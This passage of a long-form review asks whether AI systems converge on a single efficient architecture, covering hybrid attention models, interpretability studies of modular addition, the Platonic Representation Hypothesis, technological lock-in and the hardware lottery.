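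Builders can also change the architecture of a trained network. *On-Policy Attention Linearization* replaces three quarters of the attention layers in a trained transformer with recurrent ones and then trains it further, and the result keeps its ability to reason and to handle long texts. The method works with two transformers and two kinds of recurrent layer. Most of the attention layers look interchangeable with recurrent ones under the test of swapping one part and measuring the cost again.

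The remaining quarter is a harder case, because the importance of these last attention layers depends on the bar. In the smaller experiments of Merrill and colleagues, networks with about 1 billion weights had a prediction error of 0.669 as a hybrid, 0.677 with only recurrent layers and 0.682 with only attention. The worst score was less than 2% higher than the best. The last attention layers therefore hardly matter if the bar is average error, but they matter a lot if it includes finding one exact sentence in a long document. In that case, a design without them may have a very high cost ratio or fail altogether.

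Builders seem to be converging on models that mix different types of layers. According to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis*, models in 2026 most commonly use attention over the whole text in about a quarter of their layers. The paper predicts that frontier models will keep some of these layers, but fewer than half, so a frontier model with only recurrent layers would refute the prediction.

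"One merged design" seems the fairer description, because all of these networks have much in common. Both xLSTM and the transformer it is compared with alternate layers that combine tokens with feedforward layers, which process each token separately. Both are trained to predict the next token, using the same learning rule. The comparisons vary one part of the network and keep nearly everything else the same. They show that this part has several good versions, which is compatible with the single-design view.

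### How many variants come close to the best

Some researchers have counted good architectures directly by testing every member of a family. NAS-Bench-101, from 2019, covers about 423,000 small networks for recognising images. Each network repeats a block of up to five operations of three types, and the networks differ only in which operations the block uses and how they connect. The best network got 94.3% of the test images right, and more than half of the networks, over 200,000, got above 90%. A network that gets 90% right makes almost twice as many mistakes as the best one, so a score just over 90% is not a near-tie.

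NAS-Bench-201, from 2020, has a block with six connections and five options for each, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 networks. Many of these are equivalent, and removing the duplicates leaves 6,466.

The number of possible hybrids is far larger. *On-Policy Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) describes the task of choosing which layers keep full attention. For a network with 93 layers, 24 of them attention layers, as in Kimi K3, there are about 10²² ways to choose. Many of these would probably perform about equally well, since even the proportion of attention layers makes little difference. Zhang and colleagues tried five proportions with equal training compute and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts better. The last column converts their results into rough cost ratios, using an exponent of 0.05 for the total error, as in the xLSTM study:

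| Recurrent layers per attention layer | Perplexity on new text | Rough cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.65 | 1 |
| 1 | 5.66 | 1.02 |
| 7 | 5.70 | 1.11 |
| None (attention only) | 5.77 | 1.27 |
| 15 | 5.82 | 1.40 |

The exponent comes from other models and other text, so the ratios could easily be inaccurate. Still, all five versions seem to be well within a factor of 2. The best ratio of recurrent to attention layers also varies between studies. Merrill and colleagues found that seven to one did slightly worse than three to one at larger sizes, while *Every Attention Matters* reports that seven to one works well at large budgets.

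Automated searches add more variants. In 2025 ASI-Arch, a system of AI agents that proposes, programs and tests architectures, reportedly found 106 successful new ones in 1,773 experiments. All 106 were forms of linear attention, and the search had started from DeltaNet, the forerunner of Gated DeltaNet.

Near-ties of this kind don't raise N(2), which counts groups of essentially different designs. The networks in NAS-Bench-101 share the same overall plan, learning rule and objective, so they belong to one group however many of them do well. Finding only one good group in a search like this also can't support the single-design view, because the search included no other groups.

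## Whether different networks learn the same solution

Architectures that look very different can still learn the same algorithm. If a transformer and a recurrent network did so, we could treat the layers that distinguish them as interchangeable and count the two as variants of one design. One of them might still need far more compute to train, so a match would make it more plausible that there is only one efficient design, but wouldn't prove it.

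Researchers have come close to recovering a complete algorithm from a trained network only for tiny tasks. One of the best studied is modular addition, the kind used to add hours on a clock.

### Clocks and pizzas

A meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours ends at 1. This is modular addition, in which we add two numbers and start again from zero whenever we reach a fixed number called the modulus. On a clock, the modulus is 12. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to do modular addition with a modulus of 59. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 possible pairs of inputs, so they could check a network on all of them.

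The networks usually begin by placing each number on a circle, like the hours on a dial. Some then use the clock algorithm, which Neel Nanda and colleagues had already described. It adds angles. On a 12-hour dial each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Together they make 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30, or 1 o'clock. The network gives every possible answer *c* a score and picks the highest:

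clock score = cos(*w* × (*a* + *b* − *c*))

Here *a* and *b* are the two inputs and *w* is the angle between neighbouring numbers. The right answer scores 1, and 2 o'clock scores 0.87. To add the angles, the network has to multiply the coordinates of one point by those of the other, which an attention layer can do.

Other networks use what Zhong and colleagues call the pizza algorithm, which works inside the circle:

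1. Find the point halfway between the two numbers. For 10 and 3 it lies at 15 degrees, about a quarter of the way from the centre to the edge.
2. Double its angle. This gives 30 degrees, or 1 o'clock again.
3. Score the answers as before, but multiply every score by the halfway point's distance from the centre.

pizza score = |cos(*w* × (*a* − *b*) ÷ 2)| × cos(*w* × (*a* + *b* − *c*))

This takes an absolute value instead of a multiplication, and ordinary feedforward layers compute absolute values easily. The weakness is the extra factor, which is 0.26 for 10 and 3, so the right answer outscores the others by only about a quarter as much as in the clock algorithm. For 1 and 7, which are opposite each other, the halfway point is the centre of the dial and every answer scores zero.

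Networks work around this by using several circles. With a modulus of 59, two numbers 29 apart lie almost opposite each other on the first circle, but they are only 6 degrees apart on a second circle where the angle between consecutive numbers is twice as large. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one circle from a pizza network, it got 32.8% of the sums right, compared with 91.4% with three circles.

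The score a network gives the right answer depends on how far apart the inputs are in the pizza algorithm, but not in the clock algorithm. Distance irrelevance is 0 if the distance between the inputs fully determines this score and close to 1 if the distance makes no difference. It was 0.85 for a network with ordinary attention and 0.17 for one that always gave both inputs equal attention. When the researchers isolated single circles in the second network, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula for 75%.

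Small changes to the attention strength or network width abruptly changed whether a network learned the clock or the pizza algorithm. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others learned methods that didn't use a circle. A single network can contain both a clock and a pizza, so counting learned algorithms instead of designs would sometimes mean counting one network twice.

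### One algorithm or two?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks and pizzas are the same algorithm at a higher level. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us split a modular sum into smaller ones. To add 10 + 3 on a 12-hour clock, we can find the sum's remainders when divided by 3 and by 4, which are both 1. The first remainder means the answer must be 1, 4, 7 or 10, and the second means it must be 1, 5 or 9, so the answer is 1.

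A modulus of 59 can't be split this way because it is prime, but according to McCracken and colleagues, the networks do something similar. Each neuron responds to a group of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles, and the groups from different circles overlap at the right answer. They call this an abstract algorithm, a template that doesn't specify how to carry out each step. The clock and pizza algorithms are two ways of carrying out those steps.

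They tested the idea on transformers and plain feedforward networks with one to four layers. In all of them, the first-layer neurons closely followed simple waves. In all but the simplest feedforward networks, the number of circles grew only with the logarithm of the modulus. The conference version, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, reports that this growth is nearly identical for clocks and pizzas. A theorem about an idealised network shows that, for a modulus of 59, five randomly chosen circles are enough to give a 90% chance that the right answer beats every wrong one by at least a tenth of the top score. For a modulus of 5,900, nine are enough.

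Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) make the stronger claim, in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, that true clocks are possible in theory but don't arise in practice. They downloaded two of the original trained networks, a clock and a pizza, and examined the first-layer neurons that belonged to one circle. In both networks, two numbers per sum captured more than 99% of the variation in these neurons. Plotted using those two numbers, the sums formed a disc, as expected for the pizza algorithm.

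One feedforward network, which received the two inputs side by side instead of added together, differed from the others. Its neurons needed four numbers per sum, and the points lay on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. This kind of torus flattens into the disc, so the two shapes are related, but this network kept the inputs separate at a stage where the others had merged them.

Later papers still distinguish pizzas from clocks. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) cites both the unified account and the pizza, the latter as a demonstration that one task can have several algorithmic solutions. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks with several learning rules at a modulus of 31 and measured their distance irrelevance. Every network scored between 0.976 and 0.990, far above the 0.6 that separates pizzas from clocks, so this test classes them all as clocks. The test based on the disc found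 no clocks, but it examines the first layer, whereas distance irrelevance depends on the final scores.

| What we compare | Are clocks and pizzas the same? |
|---|---|
| Final answers | Yes, once training has succeeded |
| Abstract template | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues |
| Formula for the scores | No, the pizza has an extra factor |
| Shape of first-layer activity | Yes, according to Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues |
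| Individual weights | No, and they also differ between two runs of one design |

We met the same problem with merge sort and heapsort, which share a basic idea but carry it out differently. For clocks and pizzas, the higher level seems better for counting efficient designs, because both need about the same number of circles and none of these studies reports a large difference in efficiency. The template still excludes some solutions, such as a network that memorises all 3,481 sums, or one that adds the numbers in the ordinary way and then subtracts the modulus.

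Networks also learn methods other than the template. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, uses a single base-10 addition mechanism for months, weekdays and hours, rather than a separate clock for each. A language model has to learn ordinary addition anyway, so reusing it may be more efficient than learning several clocks. The method a network learns for one task can depend on the other tasks it has to do.

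However, networks with quite different designs can learn similar methods. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained a diffusion model to do modular addition with images of numbers. Like the small transformers, the model represented the numbers as waves and combined them with the rules of trigonometry, although its inputs and objective were different.

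### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Nobody can yet take a whole chatbot apart like this, so studies of large networks compare representations, the patterns of activity that encode each input. In 2024 Minyoung Huh, Brian Cheung, Tongzhou Wang and Phillip Isola proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever their architecture, training data or type of input. The name refers to Plato's idea that what we see is a shadow of a deeper reality. A photograph of a dog on a beach and the sentence "a dog on a beach" both reflect the same scene, so networks that learn enough from photographs or from text should end up with similar representations.

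Their main evidence came from giving images to one network and the matching captions to another, then checking whether the two networks placed the same items close together. For each item, they found the *k* nearest other items in each network, counted how many appeared in both lists, and divided by *k*. The score is the average over all items.

Suppose we have five items and *k* = 1, and that each network places them along a line. (Real networks use hundreds or thousands of dimensions.)

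| Item | Position in image network | Nearest item | Position in language network | Nearest item | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf | 0 | Dog | 0 | Dog | Yes |
| Dog | 1 | Wolf | 4 | Cat | No |
| Cat | 3 | Dog | 5 | Dog | Yes |
| Car | 10 | Bus | 9 | Bus | Yes |
| Bus | 12 | Car | 11 | Car | Yes |

Four of the five match, so the score is 0.8. Two unrelated networks would score *k* ÷ (*n* − 1) on average, where *n* is the number of items. That is 0.25 here, and would be about 0.01 with 1,000 items and *k* = 10. The score ignores distances, so the wolf still counts as a match even though wolf and dog are four times as far apart in the language network.

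Huh and his co-authors found that the overlap grew as the models got better. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) summarises the causes that Huh's group proposed. One is that each additional task rules out some representations. If there were 1,000 possible representations and each new task independently excluded 90% of them, three tasks would leave about one. Another is that deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and larger ones do so more strongly, which narrows the choice further.

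If this is right, differences in architecture might matter less as networks improve, as the single-design view would predict. But the claim is only about how networks encode things, so two networks could both encode wolves as similar to dogs and still use different methods to plan a journey.

### Correcting for size

Another common measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), uses more of the geometry. For each network, we make a table of how similar every pair of inputs is. CKA then measures how well the two tables match, from 0 for no relation to 1 for tables that are identical apart from scale. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) point out in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that Huh and his co-authors saw only a "very weak trend" with this measure.

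*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that large networks can score higher on similarity measures simply because they are large. One reason is width, the number of values a network uses to describe each input. If two networks use 4,000 values each and we test them on only 1,000 inputs, CKA will be fairly high even when the networks are unrelated. The other reason is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs that could match by chance, and two with 80 layers each have 6,400.

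To correct the score, they shuffle the pairs, so that the photograph of the dog goes with the caption about the bus, and repeat the whole comparison many times, including the search for the best layers. This shows how high a score can get by luck. If the real pairs score 0.40 and shuffled pairs rarely score above 0.30, the corrected score is (0.40 − 0.30) ÷ (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.14.

After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity largely disappeared for CKA and other global measures. The nearest-neighbour score still showed substantial agreement between image and language networks, though the distances to those neighbours did not converge. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a narrower claim, the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks come to place the same things near each other but do not converge on the same overall layout.

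### Similar inputs, different reasoning

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 16 language models from 8 families on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. They divided each network at the first layer where they could predict better than chance whether its answer would be right. The average similarity between networks, measured by CKA, was 0.875 before that layer and 0.274 after it. Networks of this size represent each token with well over a thousand values, which probably inflated both figures. But this should affect early and late layers about equally, so it can't easily explain the drop. The networks seem to encode a question in similar ways and then process it differently.

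The networks were also more alike on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Mathematics was the exception, with 0.76 for hard problems and 0.89 for easy ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so networks that succeed at it have to resemble each other, whereas questions about science or common sense can be answered well in several ways. They came up with this explanation after seeing the results and say that it needs separate testing. If they are right, the number of solutions varies by task, and AGI would have to handle both types of task.

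Their most awkward result for the hypothesis is that pairs of untrained networks with random weights had a higher average CKA (0.864) than trained pairs (0.612). Random networks have learned nothing about the world, so a high CKA can't by itself be evidence that two networks have learned the same things.

Nearest-neighbour overlap may be a better guide than CKA. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, made the same comparison for one pair of small models. CKA in the middle layers was about 0.81 without training and 0.01 with it, but nearest-neighbour overlap rose with training from 0.05–0.06 to 0.18–0.30. He attributes the fall in CKA to a few very large values in the trained networks that dominate the measure. This is weak evidence, since it comes from one independent researcher and covers only one pair of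 models, but it is a reason not to rely on CKA alone.

Agreement between representations also doesn't mean that the networks use them in the same way. Cárdenas Piepereit trained a small network to translate one model's activity into another's. For three pairs of models, it picked out the right question from 20 candidates 45–50% of the time, compared with 5% by guessing. But when he inserted the translated activity into the second model while it was generating text, the output moved towards the right question in only one of the three pairs.

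### Which things are related, and how far apart they are

The corrected results seemed to show that networks agree locally but not globally. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the local and global measures also differ in another way. The local nearest-neighbour score depends only on which items are related, while CKA, the global measure, also depends on how strongly they are related. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that leaves out strength. For each network, it connects all the items with the shortest possible set of links, called a minimum spanning tree, and then counts the links that the two trees share.

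In the example with five items, both networks give a tree with the same four links (wolf–dog, dog–cat, cat–car and car–bus), although three differ in length. You et al. found that in real image and language models, agreement on the links remains after the correction for size and generally increases with capability. When they also required the distances to agree, the similarity weakened and the trend flattened. However, even their medium setting was strict, because a 1% difference in length reduced a shared link's weight to 0.37.

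In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) try to explain why the studies disagree by ranking the tests by strength. Two networks that agree on all distances must also agree on neighbours, but the reverse isn't true. The original hypothesis is that networks agree on the strongest test, but its evidence comes from one of the weakest.

They also question what the other tests measure. The tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and three of the four links in our example are of this kind. In the real models, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared, so the supposedly global measure mostly repeats a local one.

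The correction for size also has a problem, because it uses the best match over all layers, and the score that shuffled pairs reach by chance rises with the number of effective dimensions. For the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction changed the trend in CKA from 0.68 to −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict this drop from individual models without comparing any two. When they chose a middle or final layer in advance, the trend with language model size kept its direction after correction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

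*Back into Plato's Cave*, another study from 2026, found that the nearest-neighbour score also collapses on large sets of items. Shi and colleagues reply that this is at least partly because the test gets harder. The 10 nearest items out of 1,000 are the closest 1%, whereas out of 100,000 they are the closest 0.01%. With the smaller set, a network might have to distinguish dogs from wolves, and with the larger set, one photograph of a spaniel from another. The score stayed roughly stable when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the number of items. So networks can agree on coarse distinctions and disagree on fine ones, and whether they count as having learned the same solution depends on the level of detail, as it did for clocks and pizzas.

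Bangachev and colleagues give a possible reason why networks agree more on which items are neighbours than on the distances between items. They treat a representation as a sum of attributes, such as "animal", "furry" and "pet". Two networks may represent a dog with the same attributes but different weights. Items that share many attributes will still be close in both networks, while the distances between other items can differ greatly.

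### Shared world, shared data or shared architecture

Networks could be alike because they describe the same world, because they trained on the same data, or because they have similar architectures. These explanations can all be partly true, but in pure form they make different predictions:

| If the only cause is | Similar architectures, untrained | Different architectures, same data | Different architectures, separate data about one world |
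|---|---|---|---|
| Shared world | Different | Alike | Alike |
| Shared data | Different | Alike | Different |
| Shared architecture | Alike | Different | Different |

The high CKA between untrained networks suggests that some of the similarity comes from architecture, but their low nearest-neighbour overlap suggests that some also comes from training. The small networks that learned modular addition mostly fit the middle column, but their data covered the entire task, so we can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the world the data describe.

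The last column matters most for the hypothesis, and comparisons of image and language networks come closest to testing it. The two types of network can train on completely separate files, but their data aren't fully independent, because people chose what to photograph and what to write about, and some image networks learn from captions. Usama and Chang cite an earlier study that identified overlap in data and tasks as a cause of similarity. Laboratories also copy one another's data and methods, which would make their networks alike even if many other solutions existed.

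Bangachev and colleagues found that language models agree better on common words than on rare ones. The disagreement shrank roughly with the square root of a word's frequency, so models would disagree about half as much on a word that is four times as common. We would expect this if each network estimates the same thing from a limited sample, but that thing could be either the world or the way people write about it. A sharper experiment would train different architectures on separate texts about one invented world, do the same for another world with different rules, and check whether networks match only when their texts describe the same world.

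Even clear evidence that networks learn the same solution wouldn't prove that they represent reality. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) borrow an example from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, in which a horse in poor light triggers the same internal state as a dog. Two networks could agree perfectly by making the same mistake. In Usama and Chang's tests, pairs of models were more alike when both answered wrongly (0.959) than when both answered correctly (0.897). Landau and Keren argue that to know what a state represents, we also have to know how the rest of the network uses it.

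### Networks and brains

Brains and language models have different architectures and learn from very different experience, so a match between them would be harder to attribute to shared architecture or experience. López-Cardona and colleagues reviewed 25 studies that used brain scans to look for such a match. In most of them, people read, listened or watched while a scanner recorded blood flow in their brains, and a network processed the same material. The researchers then fitted a linear formula to predict the brain activity from the network's activity. They treated more accurate predictions as a sign that the two were more alike.

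Several studies found that larger models predict brain activity better. However, a formula with more inputs can fit more patterns, including meaningless ones. When Lin and colleagues compared trained networks with untrained ones of the same dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Other studies did find that specific features of language contributed to the predictions. The review takes these results as support for shared representations, but most of the evidence shows only that we can calculate something about the brain from the network. The brain might use a different algorithm on the same information. Language models also learn from text that people wrote, so even in this comparison the data aren't fully independent.

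### Same result, different bill

In one of the reviewed studies, Hosseini and colleagues found that models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, matched brain data almost as well as models trained on billions. Further training made the models better at predicting text but no more like the brain. Similarity by this measure therefore reveals little about how much text a model was trained on or how well it predicts text.

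The same problem affects comparisons between designs. In the tests described earlier, an LSTM needed up to 29 times as much compute as a transformer to reach the same error. Even if the two had learned identical representations, that ratio would have excluded the LSTM from N(10). A proof that all capable networks converge would limit what training can produce, as do the theorems that a general agent must contain a world model, but it would not establish how many designs can reach that solution efficiently.

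Networks that learn modular addition can fit the same abstract template even though one has far more to learn than another. McCracken and colleagues found that a feedforward network with one hidden layer and no trainable input encoding learns every possible circle, 29 of them for a modulus of 59. Adding a layer or a trainable encoding reduces this to a handful, and they don't know why. For a modulus of 5,900, the first network would need 2,950 circles, while their theorem suggests that nine could be enough.

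## Whether today's dominant design won on merit or by lock-in

We can only compare networks that somebody has trained, and most of the large ones are transformers or close relatives. The transformer may have won on merit, if developers tried other designs and found it the best available. Its dominance may also be due to lock-in. After its early success, people specialized in it and built hardware and software to suit it, which could have made any rival look worse than it was. Both explanations could be partly true.

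### How similar the leading systems are

In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka remarks that someone comparing GPT-2, from 2019, with DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4, from 2024 and 2025, might be surprised at how little the structure has changed. In a shorter comparison, Raschka describes the documented GPT models, Llama, Qwen and Gemma as close relatives. All of them alternate attention with feedforward layers and predict the next token. They differ in how they keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range, how they mark each token's position, and how much memory their attention layers use. In Google's Gemma 3, for example, five out of six attention layers look only at nearby text.

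Language models also increasingly reuse each other's code. *The novelty exposed* (Türkoğlu, 2026) examined the language models in Hugging Face's library of reference code. Of the 48 architectures added in 2025, 39 took at least two of their three core blocks from another model, compared with 2 of 15 in 2023. In total, 47 architectures use blocks from Llama. The attention code of Alibaba's Qwen3 differs from Llama's by two added lines, two changed lines and a switch that is off by default.

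Part of the increase comes from the library's programmers, who began around 2024 to write new models by editing old ones, and Türkoğlu can't separate this effect from real similarity. The count also covers only models that predict the next token, so it would leave out a machine that learned in some other way. Even language models show some variety. The 93 in Raschka's *Inside the LLM Architecture Gallery* include hybrids with recurrent layers.

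We know much less about the closed systems. According to Raschka, OpenAI has not published complete specifications of the layers in its recent proprietary GPT models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on whether they disclosed 100 kinds of information about their main models, and the average score was 41. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each got at most 3 of the 34 points for information about what went into building a model, such as data, computing power and training methods. Those scores are for models from the first half of 2025, but *Research and Development*, a chapter of Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration for several of their largest systems. If one of these companies had quietly replaced most of the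 attention layers in its models, outsiders might not know.

Published reports also rarely show which part of a model made it better. In a sample of 40 reports, Türkoğlu found 73 claims that some part of the architecture or training was new. Only 19 came with a test that removed the part and kept everything else equal, and 34 came with no comparison. Only one report gave all three of the data mixture, the amount of text and the computing power. Language models coded these reports and no human has checked the coding yet, so the counts could be somewhat off. If a laboratory changes its architecture and doubles its data in the same year, a better model is only weak evidence that the new architecture helped.

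### How a worse option can win

The economist Brian Arthur showed that the best technology doesn't always win a fair contest. In his model (*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, 1989), people choose between technologies that improve as more people adopt them, which economists call increasing returns. *Path Dependence*, an article on the economic history site EH.net, gives railway gauges as an example, because a gauge is more valuable to a railway if more of the connecting lines use it.

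Suppose laboratories choose one after another between designs X and Y. Half of them mainly need speed and half mainly need a good memory, and they arrive in random order. Each laboratory gives a design points for how well it suits its own work:

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Speed laboratories | 6 | 4 |
| Memory laboratories | 2 | 8 |

It then adds one point for every laboratory that already uses the design, because those users write tools and train staff that others can hire.

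Y is the better design overall, with an average of 6 points against X's 4. At first every speed laboratory picks X and every memory laboratory picks Y. But if X gets seven users ahead, memory laboratories prefer it too, because its 2 points plus 7 for its lead exceed Y's 8, so everyone picks X from then on. Likewise, everyone picks Y once it is three users ahead. Until one design reaches its threshold, each arrival moves the lead by one in a random direction. The worse design, X, therefore takes over with a probability of 3 ÷ (3 + 7), or 30%, even though every laboratory makes the best choice open to it. Arthur writes in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* that small events "are not always averaged away".

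A larger difference in quality makes this kind of accident less likely. If memory laboratories gave Y 20 points instead of 8, X would need a lead of 19 and would win only 14% of the time. If all the laboratories preferred Y from the start, X would never get a user.

A much better design can still lose if it starts badly. Suppose X starts at 5 points and gains 1 with each laboratory that uses it, while Y starts at 2 and gains 3. All laboratories agree on these scores, and each picks the design with the higher current score. The first laboratory picks X, and so does every later one, because Y stays at 2. After ten laboratories X has 15 points, but Y would have had 32 if all ten had picked it. This happens without any luck, because no laboratory is willing to use Y while it is still bad.

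Some economists define lock-in more strictly. An article on FindLaw reserves the term for cases where people know of a better option and switching to it would not cost much. Nobody can show that AI is locked in to transformers in this sense, because nobody has demonstrated a better option at the scale of the leading systems. But the definition excludes cases where a rival design has had too little testing for anyone to know how good it is, and those cases matter most for counting efficient designs.

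The adoption of hybrids suggests that developers don't keep using transformers only out of habit. When tests at equal compute favoured replacing most attention layers with recurrent ones, several developers did so. But a hybrid runs on the same chips as a transformer, with mostly the same training software and the same objective. Switching to a design that needs new chips, new software and a new objective would be much harder.

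### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) applies a similar idea to computing. A research idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives.

Her main example is the neural network. By the end of the 1980s researchers had most of the ingredients of deep learning, including convolutional networks and a way to trace errors back to the weights that caused them, but deep networks took decades to win wide acceptance. The processors of the time were good at following varied instructions in sequence, but a network needs a huge number of simple multiplications at once, and the processors spent too much time moving data to and from memory. Symbolic AI, the rival approach, had two programming languages that suited it very well, LISP and Prolog.

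Graphics chips (GPUs), developed for video games and animation, rescued neural networks. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another group did the same task with two cores and four GPUs.

This history is good evidence that a strong design can look like a failure for a long time. But the lock-in ended without anyone having to persuade chip makers that neural networks would work. No one can say whether another neglected idea will be as lucky.

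Hooker thinks specialised chips make the problem worse. Capsule networks, a design for recognising images, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs and on Google's AI chips, which are built around multiplying tables of numbers. She cites estimates that a new chip took two to three years to develop and cost $30 million to $80 million. Chip makers therefore want a use that will last more than three years, so in practice they design for models that already sell. She admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware, and capsule networks might have disappointed even on chips that suited them.

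The transformer clearly gained from the hardware lottery, since it suits GPUs much better than the older recurrent networks did. Whether this counts as merit depends on which chips we use for the comparison. Suppose a rival needs half as many operations as a transformer, but today's chips perform them at a tenth of the speed. The rival then takes five times as long to train. On a chip that suited both designs equally well, it would take half as long.

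A company facing a billion-dollar training bill could easily afford to spend $80 million on a chip that would cut the bill in half. But it would first need to know that the idea works, and the university group that had the idea can't pay for the test. The hardware lottery therefore probably does the most harm to ideas at an early stage, when they are too weak to attract money.

Hardware can't fully explain why the LSTM lost to the transformer. In the matched tests, the LSTM needed many times as many operations, so it would have lost even on chips that ran both equally fast.

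*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead the field to neglect text diffusion models, which might be better in the long run. Text diffusion is a weaker example of lock-in than capsule networks, because most text diffusion models are built from transformer layers. They mainly lack software and chips tuned to the way they generate text.

### What happens when researchers remove parts

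If the parts of today's designs are there on merit, removing them should make the system worse. Researchers test this with ablations, in which they remove or change part of a system and measure the effect. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (Spiro, 2026) collects 935 ablations from 161 papers. Of the 568 that removed a whole component, 68% made the system worse, 19% made little difference and 13% improved it. Smaller changes, such as a different setting, made the system worse only 51% of the time.

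Spiro compares these results with mutations in living things. Between 1% and 6% of mutations are beneficial in the organisms he considers, and he attributes the higher figure for AI to engineers testing changes they expect to be useful. He also lists 14 features that different groups invented three to five times, including attention, gating (letting a network control how much of a signal passes through) and normalisation (keeping its internal numbers in a stable range). He concludes that engineering and evolution search similar landscapes, with only a limited number of good solutions to recurring problems.

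This would be evidence for the single-design view, but the study is weaker than its title suggests. Spiro is an independent researcher working alone, and the language model Claude extracted 795 of his 935 results. None of the 140 results he collected by hand showed an ablation improving the system, compared with 15% of those Claude extracted. Spiro thinks the hand-picked set was too narrow, which is possible, but extraction errors could also explain the difference. For example, if removing a component raises an error rate from 10% to 12% and the program treats higher numbers as better, a harmful change enters the data as an improvement.

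The 68% has a different problem, which is that researchers usually choose which parts to remove and often want to show that their own addition helps. A paper is also less likely to be published if its new component proves useless. Türkoğlu cites a 2021 study that tested many proposed changes to the transformer in one shared program and found that most did not help. This fits the suspicion that useless parts are more common than the ablations in the original papers suggest.

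The repeated inventions are also less independent than those that evolved in crows and octopuses. AI researchers read each other's papers and go to the same conferences, and Spiro says his counts are upper bounds. Attention, gating and normalisation still have four inventions each under a stricter rule that requires separate authors and fields. But that rule could still count an image researcher who borrowed attention from a paper on translation as a separate inventor.

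Even perfect ablation data would have a more basic limit, because an ablation tests only small changes to a design that somebody has already built and tuned. Removing a part from an airliner will usually make it fly worse, but that teaches us nothing about helicopters. In Spiro's own data, all 23 removals of a major component from Mamba and related recurrent designs did harm. By this test, these rivals are as well made as the transformer, and we still don't know which is more efficient.

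His count of named architectures is ambiguous in a similar way. He found 125 between 2012 and 2024, with a growth curve that levels off at about 142. Researchers may be running out of good designs, or they may have stopped looking because everyone moved to transformers, as we would expect from lock-in.

### Programmes that bet on another design

Stronger evidence would come from people who build other designs. Four programmes show how different the alternatives are and how much the evidence for them varies.

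Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, wants machines to learn a world model mainly from video. His design, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), hides part of a video, turns the hidden and visible parts into lists of numbers, and learns to predict the hidden part's list from the visible part's. Because it doesn't predict individual pixels, it can ignore unpredictable details, such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. To act, it predicts the results of many sequences of actions, chooses the sequence that should end closest to a picture of the goal, takes the first action and plans again.

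LeCun argues that text contains too little about the physical world and that errors accumulate when a model writes one token at a time. If each token had a 1% chance of making the answer permanently wrong, an answer of 100 tokens would stay correct 37% of the time and one of 1,000 tokens almost never. But the assumption that errors are permanent looks wrong for current models, which often correct a mistake many lines later. His argument about the physical world is harder to dismiss.

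Meta published V-JEPA 2 in 2025. It learned from over a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. On robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of its training data, it picked up objects and put them where a picture showed, succeeding 65–80% of the time. In a controlled comparison on a narrow range of tasks, a later model, VL-JEPA, did better than a standard image-and-text model with the same image network and training data, despite having half as many trainable weights. LeCun has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in 2026, so this approach, at least, should get a serious test.

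Rich Sutton, whose *Bitter Lesson* favoured search and learning over built-in knowledge, thinks language models learn from the wrong source. They imitate human writing, and in his view they have no goal in the world and cannot find out from experience whether they were right. He wants an agent that learns for as long as it runs. It would identify which features of its world matter, make reaching each one a subgoal, learn a skill for each subgoal, learn what each skill does, and use this knowledge to plan.

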